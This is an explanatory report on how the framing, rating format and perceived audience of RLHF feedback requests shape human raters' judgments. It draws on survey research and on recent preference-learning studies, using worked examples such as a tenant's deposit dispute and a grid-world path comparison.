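# How the wording, format and perceived audience of a feedback request change what human raters say

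## How raters' answers become training data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI model to produce outputs that they predict people will rate highly. They ask raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary chatbot users, to compare or score the model's outputs. They then train a second model to predict those judgments and use its predictions to guide further training of the first. The feedback request is everything a rater reads before judging an output: the instructions, the question, the answer options and any statement of what the answer is for.

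A feedback request is a small questionnaire, and questionnaires have long been known to influence the answers they collect. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, drew on reviews of survey research in which minor changes to the wording or order of questions dramatically changed the answers. Some of these effects did not reappear when researchers repeated the study, and others changed direction. Anyone who designs a feedback request, or uses data from one, therefore has to work out how much of an answer is due to the request rather than the output being rated.

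### One item, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user asks a model what to do about a landlord who is keeping their deposit because the carpet is worn. The model produces two replies. Reply A explains in four sentences that ordinary wear does not usually justify a deduction and that the tenant should ask in writing for an itemised list of costs. Reply B fills a page. It opens with sympathy, gives the same advice under headings, and adds an incorrect legal deadline. A rater reads both replies and the question "Which reply is more helpful?", and picks A.

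The developer stores the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" means only that the rater thought that reply was better than the other, and they may both be wrong. The record also often omits how strongly the rater preferred it. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, raters could rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced those answers to A or B before training.

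Thousands of such records train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reply's score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

rA and rB are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater picks A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices raters made as probable as possible under the formula.

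If 60 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting probability is 0.6. Solving the formula for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a differently worded question had led 70 of the same raters to pick A, the gap would be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Those ten changed answers would roughly double A's lead, even though the replies are the same. A standard reward model has no input for the wording of the request, so training attributes the whole difference to the replies. The formula also gives the same gap whether 60 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 waver and lean slightly towards A.

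Few pairs of responses in a real dataset get a hundred answers, so the reward model has to combine information from similar comparisons. Careless mistakes in both directions partly cancel out, but if the request makes raters prefer headings, for example, across thousands of items, that bias remains.

In the last step, the model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If sympathy and headings score well, the trained model will use them in replies to tenants and to people asking about other things. Developers often repeat the cycle because comparisons are most useful when the replies come from a recent version of the model. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, according to Lambert. When developers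 reuse a faulty feedback request, the fault can affect every batch of data.

### How people arrive at an answer

Tourangeau and Rasinski divided answering an attitude question into four stages: understanding the question, recalling relevant beliefs and feelings, combining them into a judgment, and turning the judgment into a response. A rater's answer to the deposit item can go wrong at any of these stages.

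A rater may take "helpful" to mean that a reply solves the tenant's problem or that it feels supportive, so two raters who agree about the replies can still disagree about the word. When a question is unclear, people use its context to interpret it. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. Support was 12.5% after neutral questions and 27.5% after a block of questions about inflation, apparently because the block led people to take the bill for an anti-inflation measure. Support did not rise this way when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire. In a replication on another unfamiliar issue, a block of related questions lost its effect when the wording made clear what the issue was.

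At the recall stage, people retrieve only a sample of what they know, and whatever comes to mind most easily is over-represented in it. A rater who has just marked down three rude replies will have tone in mind and will give B's sympathy more weight than they would have an hour earlier. A rater who knows nothing about tenancy law has no way to notice the false deadline.

When judging the replies, a rater who has spotted the wrong deadline must still decide how much it matters against B's clear layout. Someone who has understood the task as a question about tone may give the error almost no weight. Finally, the rater has to fit the judgment to the options on the screen. If the replies seem equally good and there is no button for a tie, the recorded preference is arbitrary. At this stage people may also edit their answers to stay consistent with earlier ones or to avoid looking bad.

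The four stages are more useful as a list of places where errors enter than as a description of what every rater does, since people skip stages and go back. Some raters have no view until they are asked, then build one from whatever the request makes salient. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this concern to model training. The four-stage account also neglects motives. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged it still productive but thought it should be supplemented to cover effort and social pressure.

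Satisficing is survey researchers' term for saving effort by giving an answer that is merely good enough. The psychologist Jon Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) distinguished two forms. In the milder form, people search their memories or weigh the evidence incompletely or in a biased way, as when a rater skims two replies and prefers the one that looks thorough. In the stronger form, they skip both steps, as when a rater clicks the left-hand reply every time.

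Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good to others. A rater might pick B because preferring the curt reply could look heartless to a supervisor. The deposit item probably leaves little room for this bias, since the choice reveals less about the rater than a choice between a crude joke and a clean one would. Social desirability is also easy to overuse as an explanation. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reported that some of the error once blamed on it now appeared to have other causes. A surplus of votes for B could come from raters who want to seem kind, who skim, or who sincerely prefer sympathy.

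### Changing one part of the request at a time

Finding the cause requires changing the request's framing, rating format or perceived audience while keeping the replies the same. Framing is the request's wording and surrounding description. The rating format is the form an answer must take. The perceived audience is whoever the rater believes, rightly or wrongly, will see, use or learn from the answer. Each row of the table changes one of these parts in the same starting request about the deposit replies.

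| Part altered | What the rater reads |
|---|---|
| None | Which reply is more helpful? Choose A or B. Only the research team will see your answer. |
| Framing | Which reply is less helpful? Choose A or B. Only the research team will see your answer. |
| Rating format | How helpful is each reply? Score each from 1 to 7. Only the research team will see your answer. |
| Perceived audience | Which reply is more helpful? Choose A or B. The person who wrote the prompt will see your answer. |

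A developer who gives each version of the request to a randomly chosen group of raters can attribute any difference in their answers beyond chance to the part that was changed. Survey researchers call this a split-ballot experiment. The second row has a built-in check, because the share of raters who pick A as the more helpful reply should be about the same as the share who pick B as the less helpful one.

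Ordinary requests rarely keep framing, format and perceived audience separate. A line such as "Your answers will train a model that millions of people use" frames the task by giving its purpose, and also makes the audience seem larger. Format can also convey meaning. Krosnick described respondents who read a scale from 0 to 10 differently from one running from −5 to +5, although both have eleven points. If a developer changes several parts of a request at once and the answers change, the developer cannot tell from the data which part was responsible.

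### What survey research offers to model training

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argued for treating training data collection as a branch of survey work. Much like a respondent to a web survey, a person labelling data reads a prompt and picks from a closed list of answers. Few AI researchers are trained to design such tasks, but survey methodologists have spent decades studying how to do it.

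The paper also describes how labelling tasks differ from surveys. A survey asks many different questions and then ends, whereas a labelling task repeats much the same question for each item, often until the worker decides to stop. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while labellers usually judge something else. Pollsters want to estimate what a population thinks, but developers want to predict labels for items that nobody has judged. Eckman and colleagues still place RLHF closer to opinion surveys than most labelling, because "which of these replies is more helpful?" asks for an opinion. Opinion questions are the most susceptible to context, since people often form the opinion when asked.

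An experiment by Christoph Kern and colleagues (2023) provides evidence that survey findings also apply to data labelling. They randomly assigned labellers to one of five layouts of the same task, marking tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Labellers who saw the two questions on separate screens applied both labels more often than those who saw them together, and models trained on the separate-screen labels performed better on several measures. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) reports the ranges across all five layouts. The share of tweets labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share labelled hate speech from 27% to 34%. The trained models' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on each class, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech.

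The layout of a request can therefore affect the finished model, and by enough to justify redesigning a screen. Kern's labellers were classifying tweets, however, and the effect may differ in size when raters compare two long replies. Not every concern from survey research applies to labelling. Survey researchers have argued for years about whether a "don't know" option invites people to avoid thinking. When researchers in another experiment offered it to half of the labellers, fewer than 3% chose it and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Eckman and colleagues present many of the other possible parallels with surveys as hypotheses. They suspected, for instance, that plainer instructions would improve labels, but knew of no research on this.

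Two of their recommendations can be followed without further theory. The first is to test a request on a few people before launching it, as survey teams do when they spend weeks revising questions until most people understand them the same way. The second is to publish the exact wording, examples and answer options along with the data. Developers have been slow to do this. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

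### Opinion poll or rulebook

Survey standards assume that the researcher wants to learn what respondents think. Developers often also want raters to apply criteria that aren't their own. The developer and the company supplying the raters agree on these criteria before collection starts, in instructions that Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is both survey research, because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgments, and content moderation, because the result determines which outputs a model may produce and which it suppresses. They read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards with both practices in mind. They conclude that current RLHF pipelines fall short of established survey standards on whether the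 questions measure what they are meant to measure, whose views the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. They also conclude that the moderation rules are embedded so deeply in the model that outsiders can hardly examine them. This second finding is firmer, because public documents are better evidence of what a company discloses than of what its raters read.

The distinction changes what counts as an error. Suppose the instructions for the deposit item tell raters to reject any reply with a false legal claim, and votes for A rise from 60% to 90%. A pollster would say the instruction contaminated a measurement of what people find helpful, while a moderator would say it trained the raters successfully. Both descriptions are defensible, but a developer who wrote the rule and then reports the 90% as "what people prefer" has mistaken the rule's effect for the raters'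 own preference.

### Where human judgments enter in 2026

Developers now use two other training signals alongside human comparisons. When a computer can check the result, as with a mathematics problem or an instruction to begin every sentence with the letter g, they can reward correct outputs without consulting a rater. They also use AI feedback, in which a model compares the outputs. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data altogether because collecting it is slow and expensive. A small contract with a data supplier might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000.

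People still contribute at several points. Professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or choose between two replies mid-conversation. Depending on the application, developers use these answers to train later models or only to help evaluate them. Much of the remaining paid work is writing prompts and doing tasks at the edge of what models can do.

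Automatic checks can replace raters where an answer is clearly right or wrong. This leaves raters with more of the questions about taste, tone and harm, where wording and context influence answers most. Using an AI judge for those questions does not remove this influence, because someone still has to write the question the judge answers. Eckman and colleagues also note that models trained on human data can show many of the same response biases.

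## Deciding which judgment to ask for

A rater can judge a reply by their own taste, by a written standard, by a guess at what most users want, or by what they think an AI ought to do. A request that only says "Rate this reply" leaves each rater to pick one of these, and the scores don't show which.

### One blunt reply, four scores

Suppose a user writes that their father died on Tuesday, two days after they ignored his calls, and asks whether picking up could have saved him. The model replies that it is possible, that an ambulance might have helped if he was calling about chest pain, and that his doctors can explain more. The same rater could sincerely give this reply four different scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

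| Basis of judgment | Question | Score | Rater's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own taste | How much would you like to receive this reply? | 6 | I would want a straight answer. |
| Written standard | How well does this reply follow the guidelines? | 2 | The guidelines say to acknowledge a death before giving information. |
| Guess at what most users want | How much would most users like to receive this reply? | 3 | Most people would find it cold. |
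| What an AI ought to do | How well does this reply fit how an AI should behave? | 5 | An AI shouldn't hide a painful truth from someone who asks, but this one could have been kinder. |

None of these scores is a mistake. Suppose four raters share all of these opinions, but each interprets "Rate this reply" differently. The developer sees a 6, a 2, a 3 and a 5, which looks like strong disagreement even though the raters agree completely. The average is 4, and collecting more ratings would only give a more precise average of answers to different questions.

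Existing requests ask for all four kinds of judgment. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which answer they would prefer to receive. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) added written criteria to its general guidelines, such as whether code has enough comments and follows established style. The six raters in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) read a description of a user and judged which reply served that person better. They were told not to judge correctness.

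In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rate criteria for what a model should do or avoid. Participants also ranked replies, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world. For a prompt about whether people should stop eating beef, one participant personally preferred a reply defending beef as cultural heritage to all the others, but ranked it last for the world.

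### What the developer can do with the answer

The choice of question also affects what a developer may do when they disagree with a rater. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developer's own judgment to new cases, supplying evidence, and exercising authority over how the system behaves.

"Which best fits company policy?" asks raters to apply the developer's judgment to new cases, and the developer can overrule their answers because the policy is the developer's own. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence, so a developer who ignores an answer needs some reason to think the rater is wrong. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" invites raters to exercise authority over what the system does. Their answers count because of who the raters are, even if the developer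 thinks the answers are wrong.

Coyne argues that a lone rater has no such authority. That authority requires a random or representative group, and probably also a developer who has agreed to accept the group's decisions. Without both, asking what an AI ought to do yields opinions that the developer can ignore.

A developer who wants to know what most users like can ask a representative sample of users about their own tastes and count the answers, or ask raters to guess what most users like. Raters who guess don't have to be representative, but they do have to know other people's tastes well. A specialist hired to judge code, for example, may have unusual tastes but a good sense of what beginners find confusing. The developer can only check this by comparing the specialist's guesses with beginners' own answers.

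### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation, where annotation means labelling or judging items for a dataset. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to apply their own beliefs, so that the data capture the range of views. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one belief, which the developer sets out in guidelines. The researchers argued that when developers don't choose between the two, the data neither capture different views properly nor reflect one view consistently.

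Questions about a rater's own taste, or about what an AI ought to do, are descriptive, and questions about a written standard are prescriptive. Asking raters to guess what most users want fits neither category well, because they have to set their own opinions aside but have no guideline to follow.

Röttger and colleagues tested the distinction by randomly dividing 60 people into three equal groups and having them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. The control group answered the prescriptive question but received only a short definition of hate speech.

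| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It equals (P − C)/(1 − C), where P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the descriptive group, the formula implies that C was about 67%, so the observed agreement of 74% was only slightly better than chance.

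The control group and the prescriptive group answered the same question, so the detailed guidelines account for the difference between them. Asking about "the criteria" had little effect on its own. People given only a short definition apparently relied on their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group did. A developer who wants raters to apply a standard needs to write it out in detail. The high kappa shows that raters applied the guidelines consistently, but it isn't evidence that the guidelines were good.

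The type of annotation also affects how a developer should treat disagreement. Under a written standard, disagreement points to a rater's error or a gap in the guidelines, and the developer can correct either. When raters report their own views, their disagreement may itself be a finding. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five judgments per item and kept the three that agreed most. This makes sense if everyone applies the same standard, but if raters report their tastes, it removes the judgments of people with unusual tastes.

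Asking for a personal view doesn't guarantee that raters will give one. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers in insecure jobs who, to avoid losing money, put compliance with the requester above honest subjective answers. These workers are giving a fifth kind of judgment, a guess at what the requester wants to hear.

Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply a standard, so it gives them no way to report that they think the standard is wrong. When OpenAI asked members of the public how its models should behave, some participants wanted behaviour that conflicted with the Model Spec, the company's written guidelines for its models. Raters whose task was to apply the Model Spec could not have reported this disagreement.

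Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for the raters of each one. For the reply about the father's death, doctors could check the medical claim, and bereaved people could say whether they could bear the tone.

### What makes a judgment considered

Whichever judgment a developer asks for, a rater can give it carelessly or under pressure. The philosopher John Rawls offered a standard for better judgments in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls wanted to test moral principles against people's judgments about particular cases, and so needed judgments reliable enough to serve as a test. He called these considered judgments and gave seven conditions for them:

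- The judge has nothing to fear from the decision.
- The judge has nothing personal to gain from it.
- The case involves a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain.
- Competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
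- The judge does not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

Rawls later gave a shorter description of considered judgments in a 1971 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person judging must have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to make the right decision.

Rawls was writing about justice, so the conditions need adapting for feedback on AI. A rater's answer counts as a considered judgment if it meets four conditions that a developer can check at least in part:

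- **The rater understood the item.** The developer can ask the rater to explain what the user wanted and what the reply told them.
- **The rater had time to think.** Timing records can show that someone answered too fast to have read the reply, but not that a slow rater was thinking.
- **The rater would repeat the answer.** The developer can show the item again once the rater has probably forgotten the first answer.
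- **The rater would give the same answer under an equivalent wording or with a different onlooker.** The developer can vary the wording and the audience at random. The onlooker condition takes the place of Rawls's requirement that the judge have nothing to fear or gain.

Two wordings are equivalent only if they ask for the same kind of judgment. The rater who gave the blunt reply a 6 for their own taste and a 3 for most users' taste was answering two different questions, so the gap doesn't mean their ratings are unstable.

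The adapted version drops Rawls's requirement that competent judges agree, since two people can have different tastes after equally careful thought. It also allows hypothetical cases, because raters mostly judge replies to other people's messages. This is a real drawback, since a rater who has never lost a parent can only imagine how the blunt reply would feel.

Rawls excluded judgments that people reach by applying principles, because using those judgments to test the same principles would be circular. A developer can still check whether raters who apply guidelines have understood the guidelines and would give the same answers again.

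Certainty is also missing from the adapted list. Rawls was willing to discard hesitant judgments, but critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objected that this could distort the picture of someone's moral outlook. Its example is a person with far-right commitments who also feels an uncertain pull towards equality. Discarding that person's uncertain judgments would leave only the far-right ones. Recording a rater's confidence is safer than deleting unsure answers.

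A considered judgment can still be wrong, even when the rater is capable, unhurried and well-meaning. Repeating the question will not catch every misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give consistent answers to a question the developer never meant to ask. Checks therefore have to test whether raters understood the question as well as the reply.

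### The objection that there is no view to recover

All of this assumes that raters have, or can form, judgments that survive a change of request. The main objection is that they often can't:

1. Many people who answer a question hold no view on it.
2. Many others build a preference while answering, from whatever the request makes salient.
3. A preference that a request helped to build does not exist apart from that request.
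4. For many items, therefore, a better request has no underlying judgment to recover.

The classic evidence for the first premise comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, writing in 1964. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years over a four-year period. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse concluded that large parts of the public had no meaningful beliefs even on prominent issues. Survey researchers call the answers such people give non-attitudes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68% agreement when raters repeated comparisons of AI replies.

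Answers to Converse's question about the role of government in areas such as housing and electrical power closely fitted a model in which some people never change their minds and everyone else answers at random. If x is the share of people with a fixed view, the share who take the same side twice is x + (1 − x)/2. Under this model, a typical result of 13/20 would mean that x = 0.3 and the other 70% of respondents were answering at random. The model fitted the other questions less well, and Converse thought that a small group had really changed their minds on those.

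For the second premise, the psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced opposite preferences. In one, visitors to a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The safer bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the long shot. People seem to focus on the size of the prize when they name a price and on the odds when they choose. Economists who set out to discredit the finding tried stronger incentives and other controls, but the reversals persisted.

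The problem persists when the stakes are larger. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

The third premise is the weakest. People who form a preference on the spot may still base it partly on their own concerns. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference for A. They distinguish this from having no preference, and from variation that follows features a model shouldn't learn, such as surface wording or the order of the replies. The objection therefore holds for only some items.

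### Three replies and where they fail

One reply is that some judgments are stable. Even in Converse's data, people who had brought up an issue themselves gave steadier answers about it. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated that vague questions, rather than the respondents, caused nearly all the inconsistency. If that is right, designers could make answers more consistent by rewriting the questions. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe the resulting dispute between Converse's account and the view that people hold stable "true attitudes" beneath their changing answers. Both accounts predict that answers will change, so the changes alone cannot show which account is correct.

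Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences shifted while people were making a decision, then returned to baseline within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They still concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. Stable answers also don't show that a preference existed before the request if the request itself keeps them stable. A rater who sees the same layout and the same word "helpful" twice may construct the same preference each time.

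A second reply accepts that people construct their preferences but holds that some conditions for constructing them are better than others. Slovic cites a proposal that people who design surveys of environmental values should work "as architects", helping respondents build a defensible view, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. The right conditions can make people more consistent, and two research teams eventually eliminated the betting reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people can correct their bets against a monetary value, and raters have no such value to check when they judge a reply to a grieving user. Penalties might teach raters to be consistent without improving their views.

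This reply also gives the developer a lot of power. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry that doctors who help patients form preferences about treatment may end up dominating them. A developer who chooses the information, the wording and the time allowed could similarly steer raters towards the answer it wants. Rawls's approach offers some protection, because he identified competent judges by traits such as knowledge and open-mindedness, not by their verdicts. A developer can likewise fix the conditions before seeing which answers they produce. This works less well for taste, where it is unclear what a better-informed rater would know.

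A developer can also record a missing view as missing. This requires a separate "no view" option, because "about the same" means that two responses are equally good and "neither response is valid" means that both are bad. But people without a view often answer anyway, and labellers rarely chose "don't know" in the experiment that Eckman and colleagues described. Raters who do have a view may choose the option to save effort. The option also doesn't address constructed preferences, because a rater who has just formed a view will sincerely report having one.

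Leaving out the blank answers also changes whose views the data represent. Many people who have never lost a parent might decline to judge the blunt reply, so most of the remaining scores would come from people who have. That could improve the data for a developer who wants to know what bereaved users like, but a developer who wants to know what the public thinks an AI ought to do would be missing the views of much of the public.

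## Wording the question and the instructions

Even when a developer knows which judgment to ask for, two wordings that seem equivalent can get different answers. In 1941 Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment on free speech. A random half of the sample answered "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the first group, 75% said the country should not allow such speeches, but only 54% of the second group said it should forbid them.

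Questions about AI outputs could have the same problem. Suppose a developer blocks any kind of reply at least two thirds of raters object to. With Rugg's percentages, the developer would block a reply if it asked raters whether to allow it, but not if it asked them whether to forbid it.

### Forbidding and not allowing

Researchers have repeated the comparison on many other topics. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, sets Rugg's figures beside two American results from 1989.

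| Topic | Would forbid | Would not allow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public speeches against democracy (1941) | 54% | 75% | 21 points |
| Marriage between black and white people (1989) | 19% | 32% | 13 points |
| A speech by an "admitted communist" (1989) | 34% | 35% | 1 point |

*Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), a meta-analysis of forbid/allow research since 1940, found that the effect holds across questions and experiments and is quite large on average. But its size varies so much that a designer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

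Hippler and Schwarz, in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), traced the gap to indifferent people, who answer "no" to both questions because they don't want to forbid the thing or to endorse it. If that explains all of Rugg's result, about 54% of Americans wanted a ban, 25% wanted to permit the speeches, and the other 21% had no firm wish either way. A "no" from that last group counts as opposition on the "allow" question and as tolerance on the "forbid" question. Hippler and Schwarz supported the explanation with four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

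A general habit of agreeing can't explain Rugg's result. Smith (2009), summarising earlier research in *Response Order and Response Balance Effects Experiments*, notes that people tend to accept a statement offered to them. But that habit would produce extra answers in favour of both forbidding and allowing, and Rugg found the opposite.

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, ran two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups, and concluded that "forbid" and "allow" measure the same attitude but people translate it into "yes" or "no" differently. In the four-stage account of answering, this would be a fault in the last stage. If the same is true of AI feedback, a set of replies would rank in roughly the same order with either verb, but the percentage of raters objecting to any one reply would mean little without knowing the wording.

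Holleman's later article, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* (2006), reports ten experiments on how people understand the answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions. Answers to "allow" questions had less definite meanings, which made those questions the less consistent measure.

Wording may also affect earlier stages when people have something to read before they answer, as raters always do. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. People considering whether to forbid the thing judged the arguments on both sides more evenly, and moved further from their initial opinion, than people considering whether to allow it. The article also cites research in which people asked to reject one of two options gave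 more weight to bad features than people asked to choose one. A rater asked "Which reply is less helpful?" might therefore look harder for errors than one asked "Which reply is more helpful?", and so be more likely to catch the false legal deadline in the deposit example.

### Three questions about the same paths

Questions using "forbid" and "allow" are meant to elicit the same judgment. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead used wording to steer raters towards a different judgment. Their raters watched a van cross a grid and compared pairs of short paths. In a simplified version of the game, each move subtracts a point, a coin adds a point, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50.

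Suppose a van can take either of two three-move paths. The first collects two coins but leads away from the destination, and it scores −1. The second goes straight towards the destination and scores −3. If the best route onward would earn 42 more points from the end of the first path and 48 from the end of the second, the van would finish with 41 or 45 points respectively. The second path therefore shows better driving, even though its score so far is lower.

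Which path a rater prefers depends on what they count. Most RLHF research on tasks of this kind assumes that people go by the score so far, which the paper calls partial return. They could instead go by regret, the points a path gives up compared with the best possible choices. If the second path is the best available, its regret is 0 and the first path's is 4. With these numbers as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who goes by partial return picks the first path 88% of the time, and one who goes by regret picks it 2% of the time. A developer who assumes the wrong rule will misread the choices.

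The researchers taught everyone the point values and then randomly assigned people to one of three questions, until each group had nine people who passed checks on attention and understanding:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes worked as intended. Partial return correctly predicted 65.2% of the answers to that question, compared with 54.8% when people were asked which path they preferred. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Regret correctly predicted 68.7% of those answers and 69.9% of the answers to the preference question, so people may already have been judging the driving when asked for their preference.

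A second experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so luck could make a sensible choice turn out badly or a foolish one turn out well. The researchers replaced the question about immediate outcomes with "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would take into account where the van ended up, luck included. Neither this question nor the one about decision-making significantly shifted answers in the intended direction. Instead, "prefer to start with" significantly shifted them towards regret, which ignores luck. The paper reports this shift as p < 0.05 in the main text and p < 0.01 in an appendix.

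The researchers had chosen the wordings for the first experiment by voting on which would steer people best, and one of the two winners did what they expected. Across both experiments, only one of four attempts to steer raters had a significant effect in the intended direction, and the experts who wrote the questions could not predict which one.

To see whether the wording affected training, the researchers learned rewards from many subsets of each group's answers. They counted how often a van following the learned reward drove almost perfectly, closing at least 90% of the gap between random and ideal driving. In the first experiment, both steering questions led to such driving more often than the neutral question did. In the version with tunnels, "prefer to start with" also helped, while the results for "decision-making" were mixed. The researchers judged these differences from the curves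 and did not test them for significance. In the first experiment, the decision-making question improved the learned reward even though it had barely changed the answers, which is puzzling and may be due to chance.

### How far the grid world carries over to text

Each group had only nine or ten people, so one person with an unusual way of judging paths could influence a ninth of a group's data. Each person gave up to 50 answers, and the significance tests compared answers rather than people, so the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also removed 33 of the 60 people in the first experiment for failing the checks, including 9 of 18 from the "immediate outcomes" group and 13 of 22 from the "decision-making" group. The groups that remained may therefore have differed in more than the question they read.

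The grid world was useful because everyone learned the same point values, which let the researchers calculate what each rule would predict. Nobody can do that for a reply to a grieving user, because raters of text bring their own values and may disagree about what counts as a good outcome. This could make them more open to influence from the question, or less open if they hold strong views, and the experiment doesn't show which.

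The difference between partial return and regret also matters less for text, because most RLHF for language models treats a reply as a single decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the two rules then largely coincide. They expect their approach to be more useful for models that carry out long sequences of actions. For example, a rater watching an AI agent book a trip could reward it for finding a cheap fare by luck or for checking the dates carefully.

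The two questions called for different judgments, so even in the grid world, the shift towards partial return isn't evidence of bias or unstable views. The result shows that naming the quality a developer wants can bring answers closer to it.

Teaching raters a rule had a larger effect than changing one sentence. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained people to compare paths by partial return (the score so far), gave them practice with feedback, and then asked which path had the highest score so far. Partial return predicted 75.5% of their answers, against 53.7% for an untrained group. But when asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was always better, the trained group averaged only 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. People trained to compare paths by regret averaged 6.3 for their own rule. Raters can apply a rule accurately while only partly agreeing with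 it, so answers that fit the developer's rule more closely are not evidence of the raters' considered judgment.

### Describing the system that raters judge

Instructions often describe the model as well as the task. A sentence such as "You will be testing our most advanced assistant" gives raters an expectation before they read any output, even without requesting a particular answer.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, varied what people expected of a model before they used it. Each of the 162 participants read a page that named a model and gave it scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, then used one of six GPT or Claude models. A third of the participants read about the model they would actually use, a third about a stronger model and a third about a weaker one. Everyone then used their model to recreate a target image, write a message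 to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

Before using the model, participants rated its intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Description | Average perceived intelligence before use |
|---|---|
| Stronger than the real model | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real model | 4.79 |

Most of the difference came from underselling the model. People who read a description that made it sound weaker than it was gave significantly lower ratings than those who read an accurate description. Overselling raised ratings by only 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. These effects did not vary significantly with how often people used chatbots or how comfortable they were with them.

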